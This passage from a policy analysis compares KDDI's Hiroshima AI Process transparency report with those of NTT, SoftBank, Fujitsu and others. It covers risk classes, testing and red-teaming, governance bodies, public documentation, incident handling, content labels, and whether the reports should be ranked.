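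There is a good case for handling AI incidents through KDDI's existing system, which already has trained staff, outside contacts and a route to management. A leaked address is a privacy incident whether a chatbot or a badly addressed letter caused it, and the victim needs the same quick response. A separate AI team might take hours to decide whether the model or the database behind it was at fault. The ministry found that many reporting organisations had likewise built AI risk into their existing risk or quality management, while only some had created a framework specifically for AI.

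KDDI's *External Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that an industry federation gave the company the top rating for its security work and disclosure in a survey of large listed companies in January 2026. The email breach came to light five months later. One breach doesn't prove the rating wrong, but a rating of this kind can't guarantee that a particular system is safe.

Many AI failures don't look like security incidents. If the chatbot quotes the wrong cancellation fee, security monitoring has nothing to detect, because nobody has broken in and no data has leaked. Bias can be even harder to spot, because each customer sees only their own answer and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of answers. The remedy may differ too, since a software patch won't necessarily correct what a model has learned from its training data.

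A shared system can also make it hard to learn from AI failures, because staff must pick out the AI cases before they can send lessons back to the designers, as Narihira advised. KDDI's one-word answer on using incident reports doesn't show whether staff can identify those cases. In its account of the March meeting, KDDI reaffirmed the importance of sharing information about unpredictable AI risks inside and outside the company, but announced no new procedure.

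The shared system seems sensible, but KDDI describes no step in it designed for AI. Alongside its main incident team, KDDI already runs a specialist team for the misuse of customer services, which deals with phishing and stolen accounts and has experts check new services for weak logins before launch. A similar team for AI could review the chatbot's wrong answers as well as its leaks, and add what it learns to the planning checklist.

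## How does KDDI's report compare with those of NTT, SoftBank, Fujitsu and others?

Compared with its closest Japanese peers, KDDI looks weakest on testing and on who can stop a risky project, and ordinary on watermarks and bug bounties. This comparison covers only what each company chose to write in April 2025, which may differ a good deal from its actual practices.

NTT (2025), SoftBank (2025) and Fujitsu (2025) answered the same 39 questions as KDDI, in reports with the same title. NTT and SoftBank are the fairest comparison because, like KDDI, they are telecommunications companies that offer language models, whereas Fujitsu mainly sells IT systems to companies and public bodies.

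| | KDDI | NTT | SoftBank | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | By use case, with no named levels | Unacceptable, high, limited | Prohibited, high, mid, low | Follows European ethics guidelines, with no named levels |
| Testing before release | Audit interviews; tests in an isolated environment | Outside red-teaming for public language models; internal checks for systems within organisations | Mandatory quality checks; red-teaming on some projects | Automated vulnerability scanner; simulated attacks |
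| Governance body | Advisory Board, when needed | AI risk management office; group liaison meetings | AI Ethics Committee; Risk Management Committee | AI governance headquarters; external ethics committee |
| Public documentation | Terms of use, for public services only | Test results for customers; nothing public on training data | Model cards for public models | Mostly through customer contracts |
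| Incident handling | Same system as for all other incidents | Internal records of causes; help desks planned | Set response procedure; reports no incidents | Group-wide system, with escalation adapted to AI |
| Content provenance | Research only | No built-in labels on text; left to service agreements | Research only | Not in use; research under way |

### Sorting risks

SoftBank's scheme is the easiest for an outsider to apply. SoftBank counts telecommunications as a high-risk sector, along with finance, energy, healthcare and several others. It also considers how many people will use a system, and tells staff to use projections rather than current figures. The hypothetical billing chatbot, with millions of customers, would therefore probably count as high risk. Executives would join the review before release, and further review meetings would follow every few months.

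Oddly, SoftBank's scheme also considers revenue. Revenue is relevant to SoftBank's own exposure, but a small free service for people in debt could do serious harm while earning nothing. SoftBank doesn't explain how it would weigh revenue against potential harm.

NTT names three levels and indicates that it prohibits some uses of AI, but it gives no example of a use at any level. Fujitsu names no levels. It refers instead to the European Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and to its own technology for understanding how AI incidents arise in different situations. KDDI's failure to publish its categories is therefore not unusual, though both of its telecommunications rivals list theirs.

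The reports from KDDI, NTT and SoftBank all cite the EU AI Act, which shows Europe's influence. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) describes the same emphasis on EU legislation across the first round of reports.

In its November 2025 report, Hitachi set standards of conduct for three phases: planning, social implementation, and maintenance and management. These cover the later phases that KDDI's planning checklist leaves out. A standard for the maintenance phase at least gives someone a reason to review a chatbot after launch.

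In their answers on risk, none of the four Japanese companies in the table described a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, at which a developer must add safeguards. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises its analysis of the first 20 reports, says that organisations that develop highly capable models had such thresholds. The OECD also found that larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. KDDI is a telecommunications company that builds smaller models for Japanese businesses, so it has less need of a threshold for dangerous abilities, and the lack of one is only a minor weakness in its report.

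### Testing, and the power to stop a launch

KDDI compares worst on testing. NTT, SoftBank and Fujitsu all described some form of red-teaming, while KDDI described interviews by internal auditors.

NTT tests its AI systems differently depending on who will use them. It seeks third-party red-teaming for language models that the general public uses. For retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up an organisation's own documents before answering, NTT's internal teams check that the system works and is ready to use. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited testing budget, since the public will try many more strange requests than one client's staff. But the word "seek" leaves some doubt about whether every public model gets an outside test.

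NTT also answers the question about bias directly. It changes details such as gender, age or race in an input and confirms that the output is not biased as a result. For example, a tester could give a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare the replies. KDDI reported no such comparison.

SoftBank prepares fixed sets of hostile questions for each category of risk. Its safety team analyses the answers, then uses the weak spots it finds to design more red-teaming and new training data. SoftBank also requires commercial services to pass quality assurance, and says it doesn't release those that fall short. It doesn't publish the standard, and it describes red-teaming only for the projects that undergo it, without naming them.

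Fujitsu reports that its scanner for language models covers more than 7,700 vulnerabilities, and that a separate guardrail tool blocks attacks and checks that the model doesn't produce harmful responses. It developed this technology with Ben Gurion University in Israel. The 7,700 figure describes the size of the test, but a customer would care more about how many of the attacks worked. Parts of the report read like a product catalogue, and several answers link to press releases or pages about Fujitsu's own tools.

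Testing is more useful if someone can act on a bad result. At SoftBank, staff from security, data, legal, intellectual property and AI ethics meet to review a service before release. A Risk Management Committee that includes the president decides how serious risks are and who must deal with them. An AI Ethics Committee, formed in April 2024 and including outside members, reviews a sample of cases. SoftBank's website names Tadashi Iida as Chief AI Governance Officer. He is also chief risk officer and chief information security officer, so AI governance is only part of his job.

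Fujitsu states most clearly that it can stop a project. On its website, it says that all its AI businesses must pass an ethics check by a mixed group of internal experts, and that it rejects those that can't reduce the risks found. In its 2025 report, Fujitsu described deploying this check in Japan. It also has an external committee on AI ethics and shares the committee's discussions with the board of directors.

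KDDI has outside advisers too, but it convenes them only when it sees a need, and it doesn't name anyone who can refuse a launch. NTT is closer to KDDI here. It has an AI risk management office and a group-wide policy, but it leaves each service provider to write its own detailed rules and doesn't explain who makes the final decision.

### What outsiders can read

SoftBank is also the most open of the four about its models. It publishes model cards, short documents that accompany a model, for those it makes publicly available. SoftBank says the cards cover each model's training environment, structure, limitations and safety evaluation results. KDDI offered only terms of use for ELYZA's models.

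Fujitsu gives customers information during the contract process, at the level of detail each customer requires, which suits its business. It lists what this information can include, such as the type and size of the training data, measures of accuracy, known vulnerabilities and the person responsible for the system. A bank buying a system from Fujitsu could use the list to decide what to ask for, but people whose loan applications the system rejects would not see the information.

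The OECD found the same division across the first 20 reports. Companies serving consumers published model cards or similar documents, while suppliers to businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. KDDI serves both, so the division doesn't excuse it from publishing more about what it offers consumers.

NTT shares test results with customers who buy its RAG systems. It says it keeps its training data in a manageable state but does not disclose it publicly. This offers less than KDDI's promise to provide data "only when necessary", but is clearer.

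### Incidents and labels

SoftBank reported that it had not had any incidents, but it didn't define the term. The claim is much easier to believe if "incident" means only a serious leak or a successful attack than if it includes errors such as a chatbot giving a customer a wrong price. A large company with none of those errors on record either has unusually accurate chatbots or isn't recording their mistakes. SoftBank does say that it would disclose a significant incident promptly through press releases and notices to customers, a commitment missing from KDDI's answer.

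NTT keeps internal records of reported incidents, including their root causes, and uses them to prevent repeats. It also planned to set up a help desk for each RAG project and to monitor what users type and what the system replies. Such monitoring could catch a wrong price, but both measures were still plans, so in April 2025 NTT may have been no better equipped than KDDI to notice the mistake.

Fujitsu, like KDDI, handles AI incidents within a group-wide system, but says it has adapted the escalation process to the characteristics of AI. It doesn't give details.

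KDDI, NTT and SoftBank all reported having no incentive programme, such as a bug bounty, for people who disclose flaws. NTT added that it could see the value of such a programme for large consumer services. Fujitsu said it was open to reports from outside security researchers but didn't answer the part of the question about incentives.

None of the four companies reported a working watermark or other technical label. KDDI and SoftBank were researching such tools, and Fujitsu said it was not using any. Fujitsu was leading a Japanese project to build a platform against disinformation, which would combine detection tools with other evidence about whether content is genuine.

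NTT gave a commercial reason for having no built-in label. Its services produced only text, and it thought that a message marking the text as AI-generated might spoil the user's experience, so it dealt with such messages in its service agreements. This reasoning is open to dispute, since people who read the text may never see the agreement, but the other three companies gave no reason. The OECD found that larger firms were piloting watermarks and similar tools but that adoption remained limited, so KDDI was not behind most other firms.

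### The second round

According to the OECD's list, KDDI, NTT, Fujitsu, NEC, Rakuten and Hitachi had reported again by 30 November 2026, but SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not. Any of the answers from KDDI, NTT and Fujitsu described above may therefore be out of date, while SoftBank's 2025 report was still its latest.

In Version 2.0, the OECD asks directly about both of KDDI's weak points. The form has separate boxes for internal red-teaming and red-teaming by an independent third party. The OECD also asks who has the authority to deploy a system, what evidence that person needs and which approvals come first. A company can still leave a box empty without explaining why, and a tick alone would not record the distinction NTT drew in 2025 between public models, which need an outside test, and systems for a single organisation.

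### Does a longer report mean better practice?

*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, lists the lengths of 24 reports from 2025. KDDI's has 17 pages, almost exactly the median. Of the other Japanese companies' reports, Hitachi's and NEC's have 18 pages each, Fujitsu's 17, SoftBank's 15, Rakuten's 14, Preferred Networks' 13, NTT's 12 and ABEJA's 10.

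Report length varies much more among the leading AI developers. Microsoft's report has 60 pages, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10. Anthropic's report is shorter than KDDI's, although Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable models. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, filed 22 pages, more than any Japanese company.

Page counts are a poor guide to how much each company wrote, partly because they include the OECD's questions and any links. KDDI put its many links on separate lines under its answers, and its report is five pages longer than NTT's even though NTT wrote more.

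Even on a single question, a longer answer may not be more responsive. When the OECD asked about insider-threat programmes, SoftBank replied, "We have one." That answers the question but gives almost no detail about the programme. KDDI's reply was twice as long but didn't mention insiders.

### Why the answers differ

The best evidence on how companies wrote their reports comes from interviews that Ema and colleagues held with 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations in April and May 2025. Seven of the 11 were Japanese, including KDDI, NTT, SoftBank and Fujitsu. The other four were Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. Each company's interview was online and lasted about 30 to 45 minutes, usually with one or two people who had drafted the answers.

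The researchers asked interviewees to speak as individuals and promised them anonymity. This probably encouraged frankness, though interviewing several companies together in some sessions may have discouraged it. Because of the anonymity, readers can't tell which complaints came from KDDI. The eight organisations that weren't interviewed include Anthropic and several very small firms, so the study reflects the experience of large companies, particularly Japanese ones.

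Many interviewees were unsure how much detail the OECD wanted. After reading one another's reports, some noted that the level of detail varied widely, from about 10 pages to about 60. Some suggested a limit on length because long reports are hard to read. Hersey attributed part of the "wide variance" between reports to the unstructured form.

The companies also had different readers in mind. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and a company's own staff. A supplier writing for a client's engineers has good reason to explain its testing, while a company writing for the public may prefer a few plain sentences. They proposed that each organisation state its main audience at the start of its report. This would be easy to do and would have helped with KDDI's report, which has too little detail for engineers and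 too many policy links for most customers.

The amount of work varied, with some companies mainly reorganising information they had already published and others collecting new data internally. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to other departments and coordinate their answers. KDDI largely avoided that problem because one person coordinated its text from public sources. Differences in how the companies wrote their reports may partly explain why SoftBank names its committees and KDDI doesn't.

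A company may also give a short answer to avoid disclosing too much. The OECD tells companies to leave out confidential information, and a company may run excellent tests but not describe them because the details could help an attacker. SoftBank says that it is withholding details of how it deals with vulnerabilities. KDDI usually doesn't indicate whether it is withholding something or has nothing to report.

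Some answers don't match their questions. NTT began its answer about labels on AI-generated content by describing agreements with its training data suppliers. It also describes filtering data for language models it provides, but says elsewhere that its systems use existing models without further training. Each statement could be true of a different part of this large group, but a reader comparing NTT with KDDI can't always tell which part an answer describes.

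These problems weaken some comparisons more than others. The difference on red-teaming is fairly reliable, because the OECD named the practice in its question and three companies described it. The difference on governance bodies is less reliable, because KDDI's report leaves out its AI governance secretariat.

### Should anyone rank the reports?

In June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented criteria and a sample ranking at a Tokyo meeting of company representatives, officials and academics, and some participants objected strongly. The researchers also opposed simple rankings, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A company that wanted a better score could write more about safety without doing more about it. The researchers would prefer that people give companies credit for being open when they publish a report, and leave audits and quality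 checks to other systems.

The OECD also reports that participants strongly opposed a ranking, which they thought could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The argument is a good one, even though companies have an interest in not being ranked. Suppose a scorer gave a point for every safeguard and took one away for every admitted gap. KDDI, NTT and SoftBank would each lose a point for saying that they had no incentive programme, while Fujitsu, which didn't address the matter, would lose nothing. SoftBank's claim to have had no incidents would look better than a frank account of three small ones.

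Yet the framework is also meant to let people compare companies. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* promises "transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures", and Tokyo College's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) gives comparison across countries as a reason to support the process. Investors who used the reports would very likely compare them, and one of Ema and colleagues' interviewees thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors could be a strong incentive for companies.

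A survey by Bogen and colleagues suggests a more practical way to judge a report. They asked people who knew the framework which disclosures helped them decide whom to work with and what information was missing. They also asked companies that had reported whether reporting had led them to change their own policies. A business choosing a chatbot supplier could use the first questions to compare KDDI's and SoftBank's reports without scoring them. It would learn from SoftBank's report that a service must pass quality assurance before release and where to look for a model's limitations, but it would have to ask KDDI about both.
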